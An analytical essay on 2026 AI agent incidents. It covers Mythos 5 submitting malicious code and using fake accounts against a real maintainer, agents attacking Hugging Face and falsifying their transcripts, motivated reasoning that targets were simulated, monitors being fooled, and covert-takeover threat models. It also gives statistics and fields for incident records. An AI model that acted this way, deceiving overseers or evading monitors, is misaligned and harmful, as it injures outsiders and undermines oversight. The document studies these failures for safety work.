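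Anthropic also found that one of its automated monitors would have made the same error that its staff made in July. The monitor checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### The UK institute's incident and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. It was measuring models' hacking ability with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

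In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reported that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer, and that the agent tried to discredit him with another fake account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

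AISI was at first more cautious about attributing a motive than Anthropic had been five days earlier. Its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They ran tests before answering that question, and published the results on October 23 with a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

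The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers edited a summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work. A model writes such a summary when a long task fills the space it has for text, and then continues from the summary. The researchers took the one from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Another AI model simulated the internet, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

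They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. They also stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack. This cut the rate of attacks from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 runs), though a headline could truthfully report that the model attacked people after an explicit order not to. With so few runs, the true rate under the order could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order was in the model's own notes, where developers would seldom put such a rule, and a model might give more weight to an instruction from a user.

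Anthropic and AISI found much the same pattern in two different incidents. Facts about the target changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did, while a plain statement or prohibition usually stopped it. The agreement is encouraging, but the findings are not fully independent because the two groups shared and discussed them as they worked.

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions has at least two possible explanations. The model may have known that it was about to harm someone and carried on, or it may not have considered the harm until somebody asked. Among the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, so failing to think about harm probably explains part of the gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because in some runs a model did reason about harm but dismissed the concern with a poor argument.

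Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, which was in 2026, the year it was released. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the model was permitted to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

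They suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic, which has the training records, found instances of biased reasoning during training but no increase as training went on. That is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but it does not rule out an indirect effect. Outsiders cannot check the records.

### Differences between models

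AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models in them to find out whether the July behavior was limited to one incident. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and recorded the reason the model gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
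| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same but gave different reasons for stopping. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its text limit before the exercise ended.

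Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore declined to attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Anthropic thinks that changes to training explain at least part of the drop, and it has found that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies this as the main disagreement between the two organizations. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would take a test that the newer models do not recognize as one.

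The organizations agree about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's report, examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which the model affected real people and organizations. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarized its findings as severe overreach and dishonesty.

But the rates depend heavily on the scenario. In September Anthropic had simulated a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Mythos 5.1's rate was about 100 times its rate in AISI's exercises. The two teams counted somewhat different actions and gave the model different situations, so neither figure is a general rate at which Mythos 5.1 attacks people. The ranking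 is more reliable, since Mythos 5 did worst in both.

### Where replays fall short

A model may notice that a replay is a test, which can distort the result in either direction. It may behave better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and attacking them would do no harm. In 89% of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the July incident.

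Models also claim that nothing is real when this is false, so dismissing all such results would be a mistake. Mythos 5 made this claim while attacking real people. OpenAI reported that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use, where the work was real. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing is real.

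Reading the model's reasoning is also not fully reliable, because a model does not always write down what influences it. The second of the five steps depends on this reasoning for hypotheses. Answers to direct questions can be unreliable too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. AISI found a gap between words and actions in six of seven models when it asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but a clear gap in only three when it asked whether the maintainer was real.

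Developers could make this problem worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer that trained its models never to write about attacking people might end up with models that attack without writing about it. Comparing how often a model takes an action in two versions of a situation partly avoids this problem, because the investigator can count actions without trusting the model's explanation for them.

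An investigator also cannot rerun the people and systems involved in the incident. Mythos 5 dealt with the real PyPI, its security scanners, a maintainer and a student who spotted the malware. In a replay, another model has to generate their responses. AISI can test whether Mythos 5 would submit the code again, but not whether Demir would notice it again, so replays provide little evidence of how close the attack came to succeeding.

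Most of these replays also start late. AISI's began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit malicious code. Clarifying the facts at that point did not stop it, but the replays don't show whether it would have formed the plan if it had known those facts from the beginning. The momentum that Anthropic measured suggests that an earlier warning might have worked better.

Outsiders often cannot run the right model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts and can replay the parts of the system it controls. The model's developer can also examine the training data. A regulator who can only send inputs and observe outputs will reach a less certain conclusion about the same event. If the developer updates the model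 without announcing it, the firm and the regulator will be replaying the incident with a different system.

Even a government institute may need the developer's consent to access a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before releasing it. AISI had results by October, but they came too late to inform the release decision. AISI's report does not include Anthropic's unreleased research model, so the 5.5% figure comes only from the developer's own work.

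Replaying a run also depends on an accurate record, and the agent may have written part of that record. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. Mythos 5's notes to itself during AISI's test were misleading too, though less deliberately. They called the maintainer a "persona", and every later stage of the run started from that description. AISI noticed the wording and corrected it before its experiments. If the researchers had replayed the original notes, each run would have started with the false statement that the target was not real, and they might have mistaken that error for a belief the model had newly formed.

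## From reported cases to rates and to frontier risk

A replay can measure how often a model fails once it has reached a particular moment, but not how often models reach such moments in ordinary work or how many of the resulting failures anyone hears about. People usually use counts of reported cases to estimate these, but the counts are easy to misread.

### Why a count can rise

The number of reported cases is the product of three quantities:

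*reported cases = exposure × failure rate × chance of detection and reporting*

Suppose a database recorded 100 failures of an AI product last year and 300 this year. Any of the changes in this table would explain the increase.

| What changed | Sessions | Failures per million sessions | Share detected and reported | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, for comparison | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 100 |
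| More use | 300 million | 20 | 5% | 300 |
| More failures per session | 100 million | 60 | 5% | 300 |
| More detection and reporting | 100 million | 20 | 15% | 300 |
| Much more use of a safer product, with slightly better reporting | 500 million | 10 | 6% | 300 |

The failure rate rose in only one of these cases. In the last row, each session is half as likely to go wrong as it was last year, but people use the product five times as much, so total failures rose from 2,000 to 5,000. The company could truthfully say that it had made the product safer, even though a critic would be right that the product was failing more often.

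Some of the best-known cases of 2026 came to light through better detection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It announced three incidents on July 30, the earliest from April, and later found a fourth from January. By July 30 it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. A plot of these cases by disclosure date would show a burst of failures in the summer, although they had happened over several months and Anthropic only began looking in July.

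The total also depends on what counts as one case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so the same events can be counted as 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* concluded from METR's list of 44 cases that the attack was not a one-off. The list is long enough to support that conclusion, but it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

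### Two rates from the summer of 2026

Two organizations did publish the number of runs they examined. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

That average combines models with different rates. Claude Mythos 5 was affected in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while none of the 44 runs by the other five models were affected. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall figure would have been higher even with every model behaving the same way.

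The interval is probably also too narrow, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent. According to UK AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

In its July review, Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval for that rate of roughly 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company, so they may be closer to one failure than to four.

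The review also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set included the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, 9.2 million of which showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. It found no other case as severe.

Dividing the seven runs by 9.2 million gives about 1 in 1.3 million, and dividing them by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million. The larger totals include much work that gave a model little or no opportunity to attack anyone, so neither figure means that the models were safer than the July review suggested.

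The UK rate is about 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's July review, partly because the two organizations defined failure differently. AISI counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders, whether or not it worked, while Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to somebody's real systems. The malicious code that a maintainer rejected during the UK tests would not have met Anthropic's definition.

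The runs also gave the models different opportunities to fail. AISI gave every agent open internet access and a hard challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, but a model that found its target inside the test network had little reason to look further. If only 1,000 of those runs combined an open connection with a target the model could not reach, the rate among them would have been 0.6%.

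Detection may also have differed. AISI's staff combined automated scans with expert reading of 122 runs. Anthropic used an AI agent to search more than a thousand times as many runs and identified its three incidents within a day.

Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because in both sets of tests people had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions carry. When Anthropic later ran its filters for hacking requests on the three incidents from its July report, the filters flagged them almost immediately, while processing the instructions. But such behavior also occurs in ordinary work. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents doing routine data retrieval had probed public data providers for weaknesses when the normal route failed.

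To estimate a failure rate in ordinary use from a test result, an analyst needs to know how often the test's conditions occur there. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary sessions gives an agent an impossible task, open internet access and no effective safeguards, and that 8% of those sessions fail. These conditions would add 0.8 failures per million sessions. If they arose in 1 session in 1,000, they would add 80. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions behind its own test results arise in deployment.

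Failures that spread from one agent to another are even harder to express as a rate. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 700 or so that joined the attack were 2.3% of the total but 58% of the 1,200 on the message board. Neither percentage predicts the next test well, because the agents recruited one another. Without the message board, perhaps none would have attacked Hugging Face. For some purposes, it is better to count the whole week as one failed trial.

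### What zero failures can rule out

Developers often report that a model never misbehaved in a test. The rule of three estimates which failure rates that result can rule out. If a failure happens at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rate of about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

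For the five models with no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined UK runs, the rule gives an upper limit of about 7%. But each model had only about nine runs, and a model as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without a failure 12% of the time. The UK result is therefore weak evidence that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure. If its monitors catch only one failure in ten, it would need about 30 million runs without a detected failure.

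Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four of the incidents that the company already knew about, which is a good sign. But by a similar calculation, a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. And if Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind, they were probably easier to find than any unknown incidents would be.

### Learning from disasters that have not happened

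Researchers cannot study a catastrophe by running millions of trials. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by the organization theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, asks how organizations learn from events that have happened once or never. They can study a single event in great detail, including the decisions within it and how different people interpreted them. They can also study events that almost happened and imagine others that could have. The paper treats history as one draw from many possible histories, so an organization that learns only from actual outcomes uses a tiny part of the available evidence.

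They also explained why people disagree about near misses. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them, so an airline could reasonably become more or less worried. Studying the event more closely may not settle the matter, because people in an organization can agree on a wrong interpretation.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program has estimated how close events at American nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor core. Its analysts use a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage, with a probability for each failure. They mark whatever failed during the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged, which is called the conditional core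 damage probability.

For example, suppose an event disables one cooling system and leaves two others, which fail independently 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 200. The conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 2,000. If equipment was defective for months but no accident began, the analysts instead calculate how much the defect raised the probability of core damage over that time. The program counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least 1 in 1,000.

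In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held and the corrosion injured nobody, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts estimated that this and other defects at the plant had raised the probability of core damage by about 0.006, or 1 in 170.

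An earlier event at the same plant shows why precursors are worth studying. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, and part of the core melted.

Someone could attempt the same calculation for the malicious code in the UK tests. It would start with the agent submitting the code and include every later failure needed for anyone to be harmed. If, for example, maintainers accepted such code 1 time in 20 and later checks missed it 1 time in 10, the chance of it reaching users would be 1 in 200. Nobody has measured either rate, although UK AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

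The larger obstacle is that AI researchers have no equivalent of the plant model. Nuclear engineers agree on what core damage is and on many of the sequences of events that lead to it. AI researchers disagree about which sequences, if any, lead from a cheating agent to a catastrophe, so they can't calculate how close the attack on Hugging Face came to one.

### When a small failure is evidence about frontier risk

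Even without such a model, we can ask whether a small failure has the same mechanism as the disaster people fear. The valve at Davis-Besse was informative because the same kind of fault could and did happen at another plant running at higher power.

Lemieux and Abouzeid found that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI shared a structure in which an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and substituted another. But they point out that an agent that stops safely when blocked fits the same structure. They also studied only incidents in which an agent had departed from its rules, so their work doesn't show how often blocked agents misbehave.

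An experiment provides better evidence of a mechanism. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with security flaws that were easy to exploit, so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for reward attacked it in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. This suggests that a habit of cheating learned in training can extend to breaking into an outside company, but it doesn't show that the same habit would lead a stronger model to try to escape human control.

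The mechanism also has to persist or grow as models become more capable, and a simple confusion between two database names probably would not. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but found mixed results on whether they cheat more often. The admission of mixed results is notable because Rogero's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for slowing AI development.

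Anthropic's tests are mixed in the same way. The table lists eight of its models, roughly from oldest to newest.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
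| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the first five results alone would probably have suggested that harmful behavior was rising steeply, but attempts to leave the test environment fell considerably with the next three models. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact percentages, partly because another AI system was trying to draw out bad behavior. Risk also depends on how much damage a failure does, as well as how often it happens. If a new model breaks out half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

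The last condition is that the safeguards against the failure would fail together. For example, Mythos 5's bad argument that its surroundings were simulated weakened both the model's own restraint and one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident with the malicious package, but about 50% after researchers removed the model's written reasoning. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be independent of one another.

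In the UK tests, by contrast, the safeguards that worked had little in common: an alert about unusual network traffic, a maintainer's refusal and a student's suspicion. None depended on believing what the agent had written. The incident is stronger evidence that a model will attack outsiders than that nobody would stop it.

### Was the attack on Hugging Face a warning?

Cotra thinks the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" that people could lose control of AI. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents worked together for days on difficult technical projects to pursue a goal their developer had not intended, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. But they made almost no effort to hide from people. They did try to disguise their records, with more than a dozen agents contributing to one technique, but only because they believed an automated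 scorer would read those records.

Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to people, for instance because companies may start using human judgments in more of their training. Agents with the same abilities and an interest in secrecy could operate covertly inside an AI company, using its computers and corrupting the training data for its next models. They would not need to attack an outside company, so there might be no victim to raise the alarm. If they also falsified the logs, investigators might never work out what had happened.

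She also worries about how developers respond. A company that finds a model misbehaving may shelve it and try a slightly different training method. If the next model passes the same tests, the company may have fixed the problem or may have selected a model that happens not to show it on those tests.

In her own commentary on the investigation, Cotra wrote that the attack seemed more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts with the AI company. She expected leading agents to be able to set up a covert operation within another six months.

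The "halfway" estimate is the weakest part of her case. There is no agreed scale for measuring it. Some of the difference between a lone agent editing a test and 700 agents attacking a company also comes from opportunity, since OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a shared service and many impossible tasks. Extreme events also become more likely as testing grows. If 1 in 1,000 large tests goes badly wrong, a developer that runs 100 a year has a 10% chance of seeing such a failure that year, and one that runs 2,000 has an 86% chance. A first extreme case can appear even if the models' tendencies have not changed, though the growth in testing still makes the world more dangerous.

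Her argument about secrecy holds up better. The agents showed most of the abilities it requires, and the main thing they lacked was a reason to hide from people.

Those who see the incident as an ordinary failure have a serious reply, and the blogger ndurner collected several versions of it in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. In one version, the agents used forbidden means but pursued no goal beyond the task OpenAI had given them. Marcus similarly wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system had not formed a goal of its own and was just trying to cheat on a test.

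The researcher Herbie Bradley, whom ndurner cites, takes this further. Many safety researchers predict that capable agents will protect themselves, resist correction and acquire resources, whatever their final goal. Bradley argues that cheating for reward implies none of this, and ndurner adds that the agents did not fight back when people contained them. Bradley also points out that developers have already dealt with smaller versions of the problem, such as coding agents that cheat on software tests. Customers don't want agents that cheat, so developers have a commercial reason to fix each new version too.

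Others emphasize how easy OpenAI and other services made the attack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blames faulty incentives and a supposedly isolated environment that had a network connection. The agents also used credentials for four accounts on other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University described some of these as cases in which "the front door was left open" (The Next Web, *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*). But he added that such openings are now so easy to find that an AI system can discover them by accident, which is worrying while so many remain.

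Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is probably the best evidence both that such failures can be fixed and that fixing them after the fact isn't enough. Before release, the company trained two versions of the model. One was trained on tasks designed to teach it limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Staff preferred the other version because it was easier to use, and the company released that one. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. On its ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version with more training on limits averaged about 2.8.

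But Anthropic's tests had given little warning. The version it released scored slightly worse on alignment at the time, but within the normal variation between training runs. Bradley's argument depends on developers noticing each new form of cheating before it causes serious harm, but in this case a careful developer noticed only after its model had attacked outsiders.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that better safeguards would not be enough and that nobody knew how to fix the training. The Anthropic result suggests this is too pessimistic, since more of one kind of training helped, though it did not remove the problem.

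Some of the early reassurance also needs updating. On July 22, Fortune (2026) quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. Investigators have since reported that some agents falsified their transcripts. Those agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a user. His statement about users therefore still holds, but it is narrower than it seemed in July.

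### What would separate the two views

The two sides agree about most of what the agents did, so more details about July may not change many minds. But their predictions should differ about what such agents would do once cheating no longer helped them.

Researchers could test this by rebuilding the environment in isolation, letting the agents gain forbidden access, and then convincing them that the scorer has accepted their answers. Agents that sought access only to pass should then stop using it. Agents that kept it, hid it from staff or prepared it for later agents would be strong evidence for Cotra's view. The existing record is ambiguous. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, on July 19 agents running on a different model found an old message board and continued the earlier agents' work, but they were also trying to pass tests.

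Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. Cotra understands why a company would do this but thinks researchers at OpenAI, and ideally outsiders, need to run experiments on that model. Without it, they can test only other models, and if those models don't misbehave, that might show only that they differ from the one involved in the attack.

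It would also help to know whether a repair carries over to situations it wasn't designed for. A developer could train a model against one family of failures while outsiders test it on another family that they keep secret. Equal drops in cheating on both would support the ordinary view, while a drop only where the developer trained against it would make Cotra's worry about selecting models that merely pass the tests more plausible. Anthropic has some encouraging evidence, because biased reasoning declined in its newer models before the company began tracking the problem closely. But it measured this decline in simulated scenarios, so the models might behave differently in real work.

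A model that successfully hides its behavior will also produce a clean result. Researchers can address this by planting known cover-ups among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors find 95 out of 100, finding no real cases is good evidence that cover-ups are rare, but it is weak evidence if they find only five.

### What the absence of disasters shows

In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen saw reason to worry more after the attack because it came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. He also saw reason to worry less, because Hugging Face's "inferior" Chinese AI model seemed to have defended the company well and, as far as anyone could tell, the attack had harmed nobody. He thought the overall effect was indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the reassuring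 points.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replied that the Chinese model had only analyzed the attack afterward. He also rejected the argument based on the lack of harm, because a cancer may begin with a mild cough and a hurricane with light rain. Once people know the danger is real, they can judge its severity from what they know about cancer or hurricanes, without relying on the first symptom.

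His analogies assume part of what is in dispute. People know that hurricanes get worse toward the center because they have seen many hurricanes, but nobody has watched an AI system progress from cheating to catastrophe. His Pearl Harbor example depends less on that assumption. If the first bomb hits an empty part of a ship, the sailors should still worry, because more bombs are coming. Similarly, more capable agents will get many more chances to attack, and some targets will be more fragile than Hugging Face.

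Cowen's point has some force, but one attack is a very small sample. Even if 90% of such attacks caused serious injury, a single attack would have a 10% chance of causing none. Adding Anthropic's four incidents and the UK one makes six without a known injury. If a third of such incidents injured someone, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no injuries in six.

The absence of disasters is much stronger evidence about heavily used systems. Even at one session each per week, ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users would produce about 44 billion sessions a year. If none of those sessions caused a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 15 billion on the catastrophe rate for that kind of use. A prediction of one catastrophe per billion chatbot sessions would then have been clearly wrong.

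That record can't be applied to autonomous agents with new abilities, which have had far less time to fail. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about one a year, and the most capable agents of 2026 have existed for only months. A disaster that only a more capable system could cause has had no chance to happen yet, so its absence puts no upper limit on its rate.

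## What an incident record needs to contain

Readers can compare UK AISI's failure rate with Anthropic's because both organizations published the number of runs they examined. Most accounts of AI failures omit that number, and often other facts that somebody knew at the time. One way to decide what an incident record should contain is to look at the mistakes people make when those facts are missing.

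### Eight fields and the errors they prevent

| Field | What to write down | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many sessions could have failed in this way | Treating a count of cases as a rate |
| Detection | Who or what noticed the failure, and how long that took | Mistaking better monitoring for worse behavior |
| Version and settings | The exact model, its instructions, permissions and safeguards | Applying a finding to a different system |
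| Logs | What survives, who holds it and what is missing | Relying on a retelling |
| What was known when | Dated messages, alerts and decisions | Hindsight bias |
| Rival explanations | Every explanation still open, with a confidence level | Settling on a motive too early |
| Replays | The number of runs, the results and what changed between versions | Inferring a cause from one transcript |
| Comparable runs | Cases that met the same conditions and went well | Missing what made the difference |

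The detection field should describe how the system was monitored as well as when the incident was discovered. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the record should state what the monitors could read.

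Logs need similar care because an agent may be able to edit them, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security. A record should at least state whether the agent could write to its own log.

Every entry about what people knew needs both the date of the event and the date of writing, so that readers can tell whether the writer already knew the outcome.

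People can also agree on the facts and still explain them differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an expert named Mitchell said of agents in hacking tests, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, was more struck that agents at several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized. A record should list both explanations until evidence favors one. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating models' motives, offers a reasonable standard for confidence. Because nobody can observe directly why a model acted, the paper relies on independent experiments that point to the same explanation.

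### A sample record

The freight company's deleted database shows how short a useful record can be. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At 2:14 a.m. on March 3, a coding agent deleted the live customer database while clearing out test data. A backup restored everything except one hour of orders. |
| Exposure | 412 overnight clean-up sessions since January 1. One deleted live data. |
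| Detection | An employee noticed at 7:40 a.m. No monitor looks for deletions, but staff would have noticed any other loss of the live database. |
| Version and settings | Exact model version, full prompt and list of tools attached. The agent could delete any database it could reach, without approval. |
| Logs | Complete transcript and command log. The hosting company keeps the command log, which the agent could not edit. |
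| What was known when | February 11: an engineer wrote in the team chat that the two database names were easy to confuse. March 2: the founder said in a meeting to leave live data alone, but nobody added this to the prompt. |
| Rival explanations | The agent confused the names (high confidence). It deleted live data on purpose to free up space (low). It defied the founder's instruction (ruled out, because it never received it). |
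| Replays | The agent deleted live data in 60 of 100 runs with the original names, and in 2 of 100 after a clear change of name. |
| Comparable runs | In two other sessions the agent could also reach both databases, and it cleared the right one. In the remaining 409 it could reach only test data. |

The agent deleted the live database in one of 412 sessions. That total alone makes the failure look rare, because the agent could reach the live database in only three of the sessions. If the replays are representative, a company that connected both databases every night under the old names would have an 84% chance of another deletion within two nights.

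The record also corrects the claim in the founder's post that the agent had "ignored" an instruction. It shows that renaming the database isn't enough, because a 2% chance of losing customer data each night is still far too high. The company should also take away the agent's permission to delete live data.

### What existing records contain

Public databases hold much less than this because they depend mainly on published sources. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 of the database's incidents and finds that even basic facts can be hard to settle. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use. The end of the harm is equally hard to date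 because many of the children went into foster care. Editors also have to decide whether to record one incident or one for each family.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that an editor cannot get and facts that nobody can get any more, such as the contents of destroyed logs. The database's main editing method does not explicitly handle this uncertainty, but one of the classification schemes hosted by the database does. Annotators using that scheme label each technical claim as "known" or "potential" and record their reasoning and the passage they relied on, so a later editor can check the label and upgrade it. When the paper appeared, they had done this for 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

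The OECD's automated monitor gives readers less to check. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins in two sentences and states that both companies' agents "escaped controlled environments". But a configuration error had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they did not have to escape. Someone using the summary to choose a remedy would miss that difference.

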